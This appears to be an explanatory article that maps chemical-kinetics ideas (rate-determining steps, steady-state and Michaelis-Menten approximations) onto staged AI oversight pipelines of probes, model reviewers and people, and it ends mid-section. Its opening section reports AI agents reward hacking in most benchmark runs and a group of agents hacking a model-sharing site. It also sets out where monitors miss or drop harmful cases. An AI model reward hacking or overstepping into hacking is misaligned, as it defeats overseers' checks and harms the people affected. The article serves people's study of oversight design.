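# Finding the bottleneck in AI oversight pipelines with rate-determining steps and the steady-state approximation

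## Oversight pipelines and three meanings of "bottleneck"

An AI oversight pipeline is a series of checks on an AI system's actions, in which each check passes some cases on to the next. Automated monitors usually come first and people last. Most of the monitored systems are agents, which are AI models that can browse the internet, write and run code and use other tools with little supervision. A company that runs thousands of agents needs a way to notice when one makes a mistake or oversteps its instructions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitoring prevents harm by detecting worrying behaviour and then triggering automated safeguards or a human review. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their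 own companies.

Anyone who runs a process in stages would like to know which stage holds back the rest before spending money on it. Chemists have a similar problem with reactions that go through several steps. Chemical kinetics, the study of how fast reactions run, has exact methods for finding the step that governs the overall speed, called the rate-determining step. These methods apply to oversight only by analogy. The analogy holds to the extent that a stage of monitors or reviewers behaves like a chemical step, and it also depends on what "bottleneck" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

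### Why the checks come in stages

Careful checking takes too much time to do on everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that one investigation by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, into cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take about 8 million hours, or more than 4,000 working years.

A second language model could do the reading, but Goodfire calls that slow and prohibitively expensive. Goodfire sells a cheaper kind of monitor, so it has an interest in saying so. Still, a thorough investigation is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent investigating a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The AI analysis cost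 roughly $400,000. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, so that is about $300 per transcript, or less if part of the money went on the 1.2 million file fragments they also left. At $300 each, analyzing the 481 million transcripts would cost more than $140 billion.

So pipelines start with a very lightweight check, such as an activation probe. A language model produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations, as it works, and a probe is a small classifier that reads these instead of the text. To look for reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward for a task without doing the task as intended, Goodfire averaged the activations within each of two contrasting groups of simple code examples and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the further a new set of activations points along it, the more the model's internal state resembles cheating.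 Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little work and can run in real time.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another low-compute check, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude writes an assessment of the conversation. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model's computations on the conversation are still in memory and the answer is only a few words long.

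A check like that can run on every conversation, but people can't review all of its alarms. At the setting that Zhang and colleagues report, self-assessment has a false-positive rate of 1%, so ten million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms. A natural way to sort the alarms is with a check that costs more than a probe and less than a person. Two papers from early 2026, one by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind, arrived at this arrangement separately. According to the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both systems run probes first and escalate to a language model. Anthropic's probes use all of the model's layers and cover the user's message together with the reply, while Google DeepMind's use a single middle layer and cover only the user's side.

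### OpenAI's system in March and October 2026

The pipeline that OpenAI uses to oversee its own internal agents grew considerably during 2026, from a simple design in March. At that point, the main monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full record of each agent's run, including what the agent saw, what it did, and the reasoning it wrote down. Other monitors, some of them older models, also read every run. Higher-severity cases reached a human reviewer within 30 minutes, not counting the time the review itself took.

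The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's results from five months of operation. The monitor checked tens of millions of coding runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. Many came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level.

The share of cases that one stage passes on to the next is its *escalation fraction*. The March figure is only rough because the number of runs is given as "tens of millions". The monitor escalated between 1 in 10,000 runs (if there were ten million) and 1 in 90,000 (if there were ninety million) at moderate severity. The fraction would be lower without the deliberate tests.

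A fraction that small depends on what the operator chooses to escalate as well as on how the agents behave. Goodfire measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-source models and three common benchmarks. A monitor that flagged all those runs would escalate at least half of its traffic. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because the models, the tasks and the definition of misconduct all differ. Together, though, the two sets of figures mean that a low escalation fraction is weak evidence of good behaviour.

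By autumn the chain was longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, lists four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human response. Layer 0, which should be the fastest, consists of activation probes that compute a score from the working model's internal state. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer that does roughly the job GPT-5.4 Thinking and the other monitors did in March. It reads a record and returns a judgement, and longer records take longer to read.

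Layer 2 is an investigative agent. Because it can use tools, it can presumably look for evidence beyond the record that set off the alarm and report findings rather than just a verdict, as the reviewer does. The length of this work varies with the number of leads the agent follows. Layer 3 is an automated investigation. Judging by its place in the order, it handles the fewest cases of any automated layer and spends the most on each. AI-assisted investigations can be large. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident cost $400,000, though that investigation was exceptional.

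The people at the end of the pipeline have a different job from those in March. OpenAI calls this last part "response" and says its purpose is to let responders step in before an incident gets worse. If the automated layers work, a case arrives with much of the investigation done, and the person mainly has to decide what to do about it. That should reduce the time people spend on each case. But it also puts more layers between the agent's action and the first person to hear of it, and cases can wait or drop out at each one.

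### Arrival rate, service time and backlog

Three more terms describe the flow through any such chain. The *arrival rate*, λ, is the number of cases reaching a stage per unit of time. The *service time* is the time a reviewer or monitor spends working on one case, excluding any time the case spends waiting. The *backlog* is the number of cases waiting at a stage.

As long as every stage keeps up, a stage that receives λ cases a day and escalates a fraction f of them sends f × λ cases a day to the next stage. Over several stages the fractions multiply, so three stages that each pass on a tenth of their cases leave one case in a thousand. A stage with c workers and a service time of s days per case can finish at most c/s cases a day. If more than that arrive, the backlog grows each day by the difference, and the next stage receives only f × c/s cases a day.

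OpenAI's March figures show how steeply volume can drop between the monitor and human reviewers. The monitor received tens of millions of runs in about 150 days, or between 67,000 and 600,000 a day, while about seven moderate alerts a day reached people. Even at two hours each, those alerts would have kept only two people busy. The number of staff available to read moderate alerts probably wasn't what limited the system.

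A stage can also pass on a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Suppose a probe flags 1% of its cases and forwards a random 5% of the rest. Its escalation fraction is then 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.95%, and about five in every six forwarded cases come from the random sample. However rarely the probe flags a case, the next stage still receives at least 5% of the traffic. In return, the operator can estimate how many harmful cases the probe misses. If the next stage finds three harmful cases in the sample, and recognises every harmful case it reads, then the probe failed to flag about sixty in total.

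### Checks before and after an action

Some checks hold an action until they clear it, and others review it afterward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists "blocking safeguards" and monitoring as separate defences. The March monitor reviewed actions after they happened, though SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that faster results could eventually allow checks beforehand. Claude's self-assessment also comes afterward, because Claude has to reply before it can assess the conversation.

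The effect of delay depends on whether the check comes before or after the action. If an agent takes 300 actions one after another and waits two seconds for clearance on each, it loses ten minutes. If it waits five minutes for each, it loses 25 hours, and nobody would use it. This is why fast automated stages handle most blocking checks. When the check comes afterwards, the agent loses no time. Delay then matters only for harmful actions, but it may matter a great deal, because the harm continues until somebody steps in.

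The two kinds of check also respond differently to overload. When a blocking check falls behind, its arrivals slow down, because agents on hold start no new actions. With a non-blocking check, agents keep working, so cases arrive at the full rate however long the backlog gets.

Operators can combine the two. Goodfire suggests using real-time probes to pause a run while a hack is in progress. In such a design, most actions proceed without delay, and only flagged runs stop for a slower check.

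### Which stage is the bottleneck?

People use "bottleneck" to mean the stage that limits how many cases get through, the stage that adds the most delay, or, in safety work, the stage that lets the most harm through. These can be three different stages.

METR's investigation ran into a limit on how much text its AI tools could process, and adding a few more investigators would not have raised it. Hall and Thompson recount that the team repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to increase the limit, from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million.

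Later stages of a pipeline receive little of the traffic, so an operator has to account for this when comparing the stages' caps. A stage that can finish C cases a day and receives a fraction F of all actions can support C/F actions a day. The stage with the lowest C/F caps the pipeline, and it may not have the lowest C.

Delay is waiting time plus service time, and it can be long even at a stage with spare capacity. A case that arrives at 2 a.m. waits until morning if no one reviews overnight, even when the reviewers can easily handle a full day's cases.

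Missed harm is measured by *recall*, the share of harmful cases reaching a stage that the stage flags. Zhang and colleagues report that, at its 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because these figures rely on another classifier's labels, recall against the true number of harmful conversations could be higher or lower. In a strict series, later reviewers never receive a case that an early stage drops, so they can't correct the miss. Anthropic reduces this problem by running self-assessment alongside its other classifiers, so that one can catch what another misses.

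A small invented pipeline shows how the three meanings differ. Agents take 20,000 actions a day, spread evenly over day and night, and 100 of them are harmful. A probe scores every action and forwards 5% to a model reviewer, which reads them and forwards 10% of those to five people. The people work a single eight-hour shift and need 12 minutes a case. All the checks happen after the action.

| | Probe | Model reviewer | People |
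|---|---|---|---|
| Cases arriving per day | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cases it can finish per day | 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 200 |
| Actions per day that this would support | 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 40,000 |
| Average time at the stage, waiting included | under 1 second | 15 minutes | 6.6 hours |
| Recall | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Harmful cases missed per day | 30 | 7 | 3 |

The model reviewer limits the pipeline to 22,000 actions a day. The human reviewers have the smallest capacity, but so few cases reach them that they could support almost twice that traffic. They add nearly all the delay, mostly because cases that arrive overnight wait for the shift to start. The probe is by far the fastest stage and has plenty of spare capacity, but it misses 30 of the 40 harmful actions that get through the pipeline.

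An operator who responds to the 6.6-hour average by doubling the number of people on the same shift gets little for the money. The cap stays at 22,000 and the pipeline still misses 40 harmful cases a day. The average time falls only to about 6.0 hours, because adding people to the day shift doesn't shorten the overnight wait.

Trying to catch the harm the probe misses can reduce the number of harmful cases that get reviewed. Suppose the operator makes the probe more sensitive, so that its recall rises from 70% to 85% and it forwards 10% of actions instead of 5%. The model reviewer now receives 2,000 cases a day but can finish only 1,100, so the backlog grows by 900 a day. If the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, it gets through 55% of each day's intake, including about 47 of the 85 harmful cases the probe now flags, whereas before the change it reviewed all 70 that were flagged.

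## The exact solution and the steady-state approximation for reactions in sequence

When the operator in the last example made the probe more sensitive, cases piled up in front of the model reviewer, which showed that this stage couldn't keep up. Similarly, in a chemical reaction with several steps, material collects in front of a slow step and passes quickly through a fast one. Chemists can calculate how much will collect and for how long, so they know which measurements reveal the slow step.

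The simplest sequence has two steps, A → B → C. Groves, in *Consecutive Chemical Reactions*, gives the example of the enzyme EcoRI, which turns tightly coiled rings of DNA (A) into relaxed rings (B) and then cuts these into straight pieces (C). B is an *intermediate*, a substance that one step makes and the next uses up. In an oversight pipeline, the cases between two stages correspond to B.

### The rate equations and their solution

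Both steps are *first-order*, meaning each step's output rate is proportional to the amount waiting. The *rate constant*, k, is the ratio of the two. If k is 0.01 per minute, about 1% of the waiting molecules react each minute. A molecule's chance of reacting in the next minute doesn't depend on how many others are waiting or how long it has already waited.

Call the rate constants k₁ for A → B and k₂ for B → C, and write dA/dt for the rate at which the amount of A changes. The rate equations are:

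- dA/dt = −k₁A
- dB/dt = k₁A − k₂B
- dC/dt = k₂B

*Lecture 4 Complex Reaction Mechanisms*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a method for writing such equations. The equation for each substance has one term for every step the substance takes part in, with a plus sign if the step makes it and a minus sign if the step uses it up. B takes part in two steps, so its equation has two terms.

Suppose that only A is present at the start, in the amount A₀. The equation for A describes ordinary exponential decay. Putting its solution into the equation for B gives an equation that also has an exact solution, and C is whatever remains of A₀:

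- A = A₀ e^(−k₁t)
- B = A₀ × k₁/(k₂ − k₁) × (e^(−k₁t) − e^(−k₂t))
- C = A₀ × [1 + (k₁e^(−k₂t) − k₂e^(−k₁t))/(k₂ − k₁)]

If both constants equal k, the last two formulas become 0/0, and we use their limits instead: B = A₀kt e^(−kt) and C = A₀[1 − (1 + kt)e^(−kt)].

B starts at zero, rises while there is plenty of A, and then falls as the supply runs down. It peaks when the first step makes it exactly as fast as the second uses it up. Setting dB/dt to zero gives the time of the peak:

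t = ln(k₂/k₁)/(k₂ − k₁)

Groves sets this as an exercise, because someone who wants relaxed rings of DNA has to stop the reaction at the right moment. The peak height as a share of A₀ is (k₁/k₂)^(k₂/(k₂ − k₁)), which depends only on the ratio of the two rate constants.

A molecule waits 1/k₁ on average as A and 1/k₂ as B, so its mean completion time is 1/k₁ + 1/k₂. *The accuracy of biochemical interactions is ensured by endothermic stepwise kinetics* (2016) shows that the mean time for a longer chain is also the sum of the mean waits when no step runs backwards. *Mathematical Modeling in Drug Metabolism and Pharmacokinetics* uses the same sum for drugs, adding the mean time a drug takes to reach the bloodstream to the mean time it stays there.

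### Why output timing can't identify the slow step

If k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 10 per hour, the mean completion time is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 hours. Swapping the two constants, so that the fast step comes first, changes neither the mean nor the curve for C. The swap reverses the sign of both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction in the formula for C, so the fraction stays the same. Every molecule goes through one slow step and one fast step, and the total time doesn't depend on which comes first.

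The table shows both orders, as percentages of A₀, calculated from the formulas above.

| Time (hours) | A, slow step first | B, slow step first | A, fast step first | B, fast step first | C, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5 | 6.0 | 36.8 | 59.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.256 | 77.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 77.4 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 85.0 |

After an hour, 59.1% of the material has become C in either case. The rest is mostly A if the slow step comes first, and almost all B if the fast step does. A chemist who measured only C, however precisely, could work out that the constants were 1 and 10 but not which constant belonged to which step. This is known as the slow-fast ambiguity. Similarly, if both stages of a pipeline were first-order, an operator who logged only when cases entered and left the pipeline couldn't tell from the log which stage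 was slow.

The amount of B shows which step is slower. B equals k₁ multiplied by an expression that doesn't change when the two constants are swapped, so at every moment there is exactly ten times as much B when the fast step comes first. The peak alone is enough to identify the slower step. When the two constants are equal, B peaks at 1/e, or 36.8%, of the starting amount. A higher peak means the second step has the smaller constant, and a lower peak means the first step does.

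This works only if B is measured as a share of the starting amount, because B's curve also has the same shape in both orders and differs only in height. Pharmacologists run into this problem with long-acting injections, which leave a store of the drug in muscle or under the skin (A). The drug seeps from there into the blood (B), and the body then eliminates it (C). A blood test gives a concentration, and converting that into an amount requires knowing the volume through which the drug has spread.

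*Flip-Flop Pharmacokinetics in Pregnancy and the Future of Obstetric Pharmacology* (Eke, 2026) describes the resulting mistake. When a drug enters the blood more slowly than the body eliminates it, the late part of the concentration curve reflects slow entry. A doctor who sees only that curve may conclude that elimination is slow. Eke's remedies include sampling both early and late, comparing formulations, and giving an intravenous dose. The intravenous dose is the most direct because it puts the drug straight into the blood, leaving elimination as the only step.

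Data from oral doses can help in modelling injected lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection. *Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, Efficacy and Drug Resistance Selection of Injectable Long‐Acting Lenacapavir* takes the elimination constant from the late slope after an oral dose, then uses the formula above to find the absorption constant from the time of the peak. For the injected forms, which enter the blood more slowly than the body eliminates them, the model keeps the oral elimination constant and estimates absorption and the volume through which the drug spreads.

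An operator has an easier job than a pharmacologist here, because the operator can count the cases waiting between two stages and so has no unknown volume to estimate. The operator could also send some test cases straight to the second stage, which would be roughly equivalent to the intravenous dose.

### The slowest-step rule

Late in the reaction, the smaller rate constant alone determines how fast the unfinished material declines. With constants of 1 and 10 per hour, e^(−10t) has fallen below 1% after half an hour, while e^(−t) is still at 61%. From then on, the amount of unfinished material falls almost exactly as e^(−t), halving every 42 minutes. This holds whichever step comes first, because the term with the larger constant always dies away sooner.

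If one constant is much smaller than the other, this late behaviour covers nearly the whole reaction. *Lecture 4* works out the limit in each direction and gets the same formula both times:

C ≈ A₀(1 − e^(−k_slow t))

This is the formula for a single first-order step with the smaller constant. It is the basis of the slowest-step rule, by which the step with the smallest rate constant determines the overall rate and speeding up the other step barely helps. In the example, doubling the larger constant cuts the mean completion time from 1.1 hours to 1.05, while doubling the smaller one cuts it to 0.6.

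The rule doesn't apply when the constants are similar, because neither step is rate-determining. If both constants are 2 per hour, the mean time is one hour, and doubling either one cuts it to 45 minutes. Control coefficients measure each step's share of control in such cases.

The word "slowest" can also mislead. Reaction Engineering Basics' *Reaction Mechanisms and Mechanistic Rate Expressions* objects to it because, once a reaction with short-lived intermediates gets going, all its steps run at the same net rate. This holds when each step happens once for every overall reaction. In the example with the slow step first, after an hour A turns into B at 36.8% of A₀ per hour, and B turns into C at 40.9% of A₀ per hour. The rate constants differ by a factor of ten, but the rates differ by only about a tenth because there is nine times as much A as B.

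Reaction Engineering Basics adds that if the rate-determining step ran more slowly than the steps before it, the material in front of it would build up until a chemist could see it. This is a good reason to avoid calling the step "slowest" in reactions whose intermediates stay scarce, which that chapter covers. But with the fast step first, B reaches 77% of the starting material, and early on the second step does run more slowly than the first. Reaction Engineering Basics prefers to call the rate-determining step the kinetic bottleneck, and warns that some reactions don't have one.

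### The steady-state approximation

Two first-order steps in sequence have an exact solution, but most reactions don't. When two substances have to meet to react, the equations multiply unknown amounts together and usually can't be solved exactly. Chemists then use the *steady-state approximation*, which assumes that an intermediate is made and used up at equal rates. Reaction Engineering Basics traces the idea to a 1907 paper by Bodenstein and Lind. The entry *steady state (stationary state)* in the glossary of IUPAC, the body that standardises chemical terms, restricts the approximation to unstable intermediates in low concentration.

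For A → B → C, setting dB/dt to zero gives k₁A = k₂B, so

B ≈ (k₁/k₂)A

The output rate k₂B is then approximately k₁A, and C ≈ A₀(1 − e^(−k₁t)). The approximation replaces the differential equation for each intermediate with an algebraic one, so a reaction with ten intermediates has ten fewer differential equations to solve.

The approximation sets B's rate of change to zero, but B still changes. It falls in fixed proportion to A, which is why many authors call this the *quasi*-steady-state approximation.

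The exact solution shows when this is safe. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for A gives

B/A = k₁/(k₂ − k₁) × (1 − e^(−(k₂ − k₁)t))

This is close to k₁/k₂ only if k₂ is much larger than k₁, so that k₂ − k₁ is nearly k₂, and enough time has passed for the bracket to get close to 1. With k₂ this large, the start-up period lasts a few multiples of 1/k₂.

The textbook chapter *Steady-State Approximation* plots the case k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 10. If both constants are per hour, B peaks after 0.256 hours at 7.7% of the starting A. The ratio B/A is 0.066 after 0.1 hours, 0.104 after 0.3 hours and 0.110 after 0.5 hours, and it settles at 0.111. The steady-state approximation gives 0.100 throughout.

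So in the long run the approximation is 10% too low, because it sets dB/dt to zero although B is falling at about k₁B per hour. The relative error is k₁/k₂, so with k₂ = 100 it would be only 1%. Before the peak, the approximation is too high. At time zero it puts B at 10% of A₀, when no B has formed yet. It is exact only at the peak, where dB/dt is zero.

The error in the predicted output is large early on and shrinks later. After 0.1 hours, the approximation predicts that 9.5% of the material has become C, nearly three times the true 3.6%. After two hours, it predicts 86.5%, compared with the true 85.0%. By then the predicted curve is about six minutes ahead of the real one, which is roughly the time a molecule spends as B.

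The approximation fails when the fast step comes first. If k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 1, the formula becomes B ≈ 10A, so at time zero it predicts ten times as much B as there is material. After an hour nearly all the A has gone, and the formula predicts that B is 0.05% of A₀, when the true figure is 41%. Waiting longer makes this worse because A disappears much faster than B, so the ratio B/A never settles. After an hour it is already about 9,000. Even with equal constants, the ratio keeps growing in proportion to time.

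The approximation therefore suits an intermediate that comes after a slow step and before a fast one. When the second step is the slow one, a large amount of B builds up before it, and the approximation gets that amount wrong.

These examples all start with a single batch of A, whereas agents send new cases to a pipeline all the time. With a constant inflow of λ per hour, A settles at λ/k₁ and B at λ/k₂. The steady state is then exact, and it doesn't matter which constant is larger. However, both steps have to settle first, which takes a few multiples of whichever is longer, 1/k₁ or 1/k₂. If the inflow varies, B keeps pace only with changes that are slow compared with 1/k₂. (Queues settle according to different rules, and can take much longer.)

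### A first step that can run backwards

Many intermediates can turn back into what they came from, much as a reviewer might return a case to an earlier stage. Let B turn back into A with rate constant k₋₁:

A ⇌ B → C

There are now two ways for B to disappear, so dB/dt = k₁A − (k₋₁ + k₂)B. Setting this to zero gives B ≈ k₁A/(k₋₁ + k₂), and C forms at the rate

k₁A × k₂/(k₋₁ + k₂)

The fraction at the end is the share of B molecules that go on to C instead of back to A, so the overall rate is the rate at which A turns into B multiplied by that share.

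If k₂ is much larger than k₋₁, almost every B becomes C and the rate is close to k₁A. This is the limit of a slow first step, and it behaves like the irreversible case above. If k₋₁ is much larger than k₂, almost every B turns back into A. A and B then turn into each other many times before much C forms, and their ratio stays close to its equilibrium value, B/A = k₁/k₋₁. The second step slowly converts this mixture to C at the rate (k₁/k₋₁)k₂A. Chemists call this limit a *pre-equilibrium*.

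With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 10 per hour, the effect of k₂ on the overall rate depends on k₋₁. If k₋₁ = 0.1 per hour, C forms at 0.990 × A per hour, and doubling k₂ raises this only to 0.995 × A. If k₋₁ = 1,000 per hour, C forms at 0.0099 × A per hour, and doubling k₂ nearly doubles the rate, even though k₂ is already ten times k₁. So when steps can run backwards, the step with the smallest forward rate constant may not be the bottleneck.

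In the pre-equilibrium limit, *Steady-State Approximation* calls the final step rate-determining and says that the earlier steps control the amount of the intermediate. That is a fair description, but the final step doesn't have sole control, since doubling k₁ doubles the overall rate just as doubling k₂ does. *Lecture 4* points out that measuring the overall constant k₁k₂/k₋₁ doesn't reveal any of the three constants separately.

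Both limits come from the steady-state formula, so they hold only while B stays scarce. According to Groves, this requires k₁ to be much smaller than k₋₁ + k₂. The Goodman Group's *kinetics notes*, from the University of Cambridge, include a case that violates this condition, with k₁ = 1.5, k₋₁ = 1.0 and k₂ = 0.1. In the exact solution for these values, B reaches about 54% of the starting material. Late in the reaction, the unfinished material decays with a rate constant of 0.059, whereas the steady-state formula gives 0.136, more than twice as fast.

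The pre-equilibrium approximation still works here if the calculation counts the material held as B. At equilibrium there is 1.5 times as much B as A, so B makes up 60% of the unfinished material. The second step consumes B with a rate constant of 0.1, so it consumes the unfinished material as a whole with a rate constant of 0.06, which is very close to the true value.

The Goodman Group notes that the pre-equilibrium approximation is also poor at the start of the reaction, because it puts A and B at their equilibrium ratio at once, but often follows the rest of the reaction quite well. *Lecture 4* compares it with a numerical solution for a similar reaction and finds that it overestimates the product throughout. The extra product it predicts at the start stays in the total from then on.

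### Enzymes and saturation

In every reaction so far, doubling all the amounts doubled the rate. Enzymes behave differently because there is a limited number of them. An enzyme, E, binds a molecule of the substance it acts on, its *substrate* S, to form a complex, ES. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product, P, which frees the enzyme for another round:

E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

The complex is the intermediate. With k₁ for binding, k₋₁ for falling apart and k₂ for making the product, the derivation takes three steps.

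1. The total amount of enzyme, E₀, stays the same, so the free enzyme is E₀ − ES. The complex forms at the rate k₁(E₀ − ES)S and disappears at the rate (k₋₁ + k₂)ES.
2. The steady-state approximation sets these two rates equal. Solving for the complex gives ES = E₀S/(Kₘ + S), where Kₘ = (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₁ is the *Michaelis constant*.
3. The product forms at the rate k₂ES, so the overall rate is v = k₂E₀S/(Kₘ + S).

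This last formula is the Michaelis-Menten law. When S is much smaller than Kₘ, the rate is close to (k₂E₀/Kₘ)S, and the enzyme acts like a first-order step. When S is much larger than Kₘ, nearly every enzyme molecule is busy, and the rate levels off at its maximum, k₂E₀. Raising S from a tenth of Kₘ to Kₘ takes the rate from 9% of the maximum to 50%, but raising S from 10Kₘ to 100Kₘ takes the rate only from 91% to 99%. At that point, making product much faster requires more enzyme or a faster enzyme.

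*Steady-State Approximation* explains the rate-determining step with an hourglass that has two openings of different sizes, the smaller of which sets the pace. The hourglass describes a saturated enzyme better than a first-order step, because sand runs through an opening at nearly the same rate however much lies above it, whereas a first-order step speeds up as material collects in front of it. Saturation is also the part of chemical kinetics that looks most like human review, because a team has a limited number of reviewers and each can work on only so many cases at once.

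The law has a striking consequence when substrate keeps arriving. At a steady state the enzyme has to use up substrate as fast as it comes in. Writing u for the inflow divided by the maximum rate k₂E₀, the law gives

S = Kₘ × u/(1 − u)

*On the quasi-steady-state approximation in an open Michaelis–Menten reaction mechanism* (2021) plots a case, in arbitrary units, with k₁ = 1, k₋₁ = 1, k₂ = 3, E₀ = 1 and an inflow of 2.5. Kₘ is 4 and the maximum rate is 3, so substrate levels off at 20. If the inflow rose by 16%, to 2.9, substrate would level off at 116, nearly six times as high. At an inflow of 3 or more, it would never level off. First-order steps have no maximum rate, because they speed up in proportion to the amount of reactant.

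### When the Michaelis-Menten law holds

Chemists derived this law in two ways. As *The Michaelis–Menten Reaction at Low Substrate Concentrations* recounts, Michaelis and Menten assumed in 1913 that binding was close to equilibrium, which in effect requires k₂ to be small. This pre-equilibrium limit gives a law of the same form, with k₋₁/k₁ in place of Kₘ. Briggs and Haldane later derived the steady-state version for systems with little enzyme. For decades, the usual test for this condition was that E₀ be much smaller than the starting substrate, S₀.

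Segel and Slemrod (1989), in *The Quasi-Steady-State Assumption*, found that this test was too strict. They estimated two time scales. While S is still close to S₀, the complex approaches its steady level in about 1/(k₁(S₀ + Kₘ)). The substrate then runs down over about (S₀ + Kₘ)/(k₂E₀). The approximation needs the first time to be much shorter than the second, so that the complex can adjust as the substrate level falls.

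It also needs the start-up to use up very little substrate, since otherwise the calculation begins from the wrong amount. At the start, the enzyme binds substrate at the rate k₁E₀S₀. Multiplying this by the start-up time and dividing by S₀ gives the share used up, which has to be small:

E₀/(S₀ + Kₘ) ≪ 1

Whenever this is true, the start-up is also short enough, so Segel and Slemrod's condition only requires that E₀ be much smaller than S₀ + Kₘ. The reasoning is similar for A → B → C, where the start-up lasts about 1/k₂ and uses up a fraction of about k₁/k₂ of A.

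Segel and Slemrod checked the condition numerically, with S₀ equal to Kₘ and k₋₁ ten times k₂. When E₀/(S₀ + Kₘ) was 0.01, only 1% of the free substrate was gone by the time the complex peaked. The loss was 12% at a ratio of 0.1 and 61% at a ratio of 1. In the last case the reaction eventually followed the approximation, but from a very different starting point. They also tried equal amounts of enzyme and substrate, which fails the older test, and the approximation was still good with Kₘ 90 times as large as S₀.

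That result matters in biology because living cells often contain about as much enzyme as substrate, though this depends on the kind of reaction. According to *Misuse of the Michaelis–Menten rate law for protein interaction networks*, enzymes in ordinary metabolism are typically about a thousand times scarcer than their substrates, so the condition is easy to meet. In protein interaction networks, the substrate is itself a protein, and the condition can fail.

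Later work tightened the condition again. *On the quasi-steady-state approximation in an open Michaelis–Menten reaction mechanism* describes the almost universally accepted test as E₀ ≪ Kₘ, which leaves out the starting substrate. In *Accuracy versus Predominance*, Srivastava, Eilertsen and colleagues (2025) agree that this condition makes the approximation accurate, but argue that a valid approximation should also be more accurate than alternatives, such as the one for small k₂. That requires E₀ to be much smaller than k₂/k₁, which is only one part of Kₘ.

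The gap between the two tests can be large. One of their examples has E₀ = 1, k₁ = 0.1, k₋₁ = 10 and k₂ = 0.1. Kₘ is then 101, so E₀ is about 1% of Kₘ and the example easily passes the usual test. But k₂/k₁ is 1, the same as E₀, so it fails the stricter test. The usual test is enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate, but the stricter one matters when choosing between approximations.

These conditions all concern averages. When there are few molecules, their numbers also fluctuate randomly, and an approximation can predict the average correctly without predicting the fluctuations. *Timescale disparity and the reduction of the chemical master equation* (2026) cites an earlier study of an enzyme with a constant inflow of substrate, in which a stochastic version of the steady-state approximation overestimated how much the amount of substrate varied.

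## How chemists measure which step controls the rate

Chemists measure how much a step controls the overall rate by asking how much that rate would change if that step became slightly faster and the others stayed as they were. Comparing the rates of the steps doesn't reveal the slow one, because all the steps in a chain of one-way reactions run at the same rate once the chain has settled.

According to IUPAC's *rate-determining step (rate-limiting step)*, some chemists have used "rate-determining" and "rate-limiting" only for a slow first step followed by fast steps. IUPAC recommends treating both terms as synonyms of "rate-controlling".

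### IUPAC's control function

IUPAC's *rate-controlling step* (1997) gives that name to the step whose rate constant affects the overall rate, v, more than any other's. The measure of the effect is the *control function*:

CF = ∂ ln v / ∂ ln k

A step's degree of rate control is the percentage change in the overall rate per one percent change in the step's rate constant, k. The rate constants of the other steps and all the equilibrium constants stay fixed. For a reversible step, the equilibrium constant K is the forward rate constant divided by the reverse one, so a chemist who raises the forward constant by 1% must also raise the reverse constant by 1%.

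That condition resolves an apparent contradiction in pre-equilibrium, where doubling k₁ alone doubles the overall rate even though the second step is supposed to be rate-determining. A catalyst can't double k₁ alone, because it speeds up the forward and reverse reactions by the same factor.

IUPAC's own example has a reversible step followed by a second reaction:

A + B ⇌ C, then C + D → products

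With C at steady state, the overall rate is v = k₁k₂ABD/(k₋₁ + k₂D). IUPAC works out the two extremes. If k₂D is much larger than k₋₁, the first step controls the rate, and if it is much smaller, the second step does. The cases in between follow from the definition. Writing k₋₁ as k₁/K and taking logarithms gives

ln v = ln k₁ + ln k₂ + ln(ABD) − ln(k₁/K + k₂D)

Differentiating with K fixed gives the two control functions:

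- CF₁ = 1 − k₋₁/(k₋₁ + k₂D) = k₂D/(k₋₁ + k₂D)
- CF₂ = 1 − k₂D/(k₋₁ + k₂D) = k₋₁/(k₋₁ + k₂D)

CF₁ and CF₂ add up to one. CF₁ is also the share of C molecules that become product, and CF₂ is the share that turn back. If most C molecules turn back, the second step has most of the control.

The step that controls the rate can therefore change without any change in the rate constants. The table uses k₋₁ = 10 and k₂ = 1, in arbitrary units, and varies only the amount of D.

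| Amount of D | CF₁ | CF₂ | Slowdown with deuterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 5.95 times |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 5.55 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 times |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.45 times |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.05 times |

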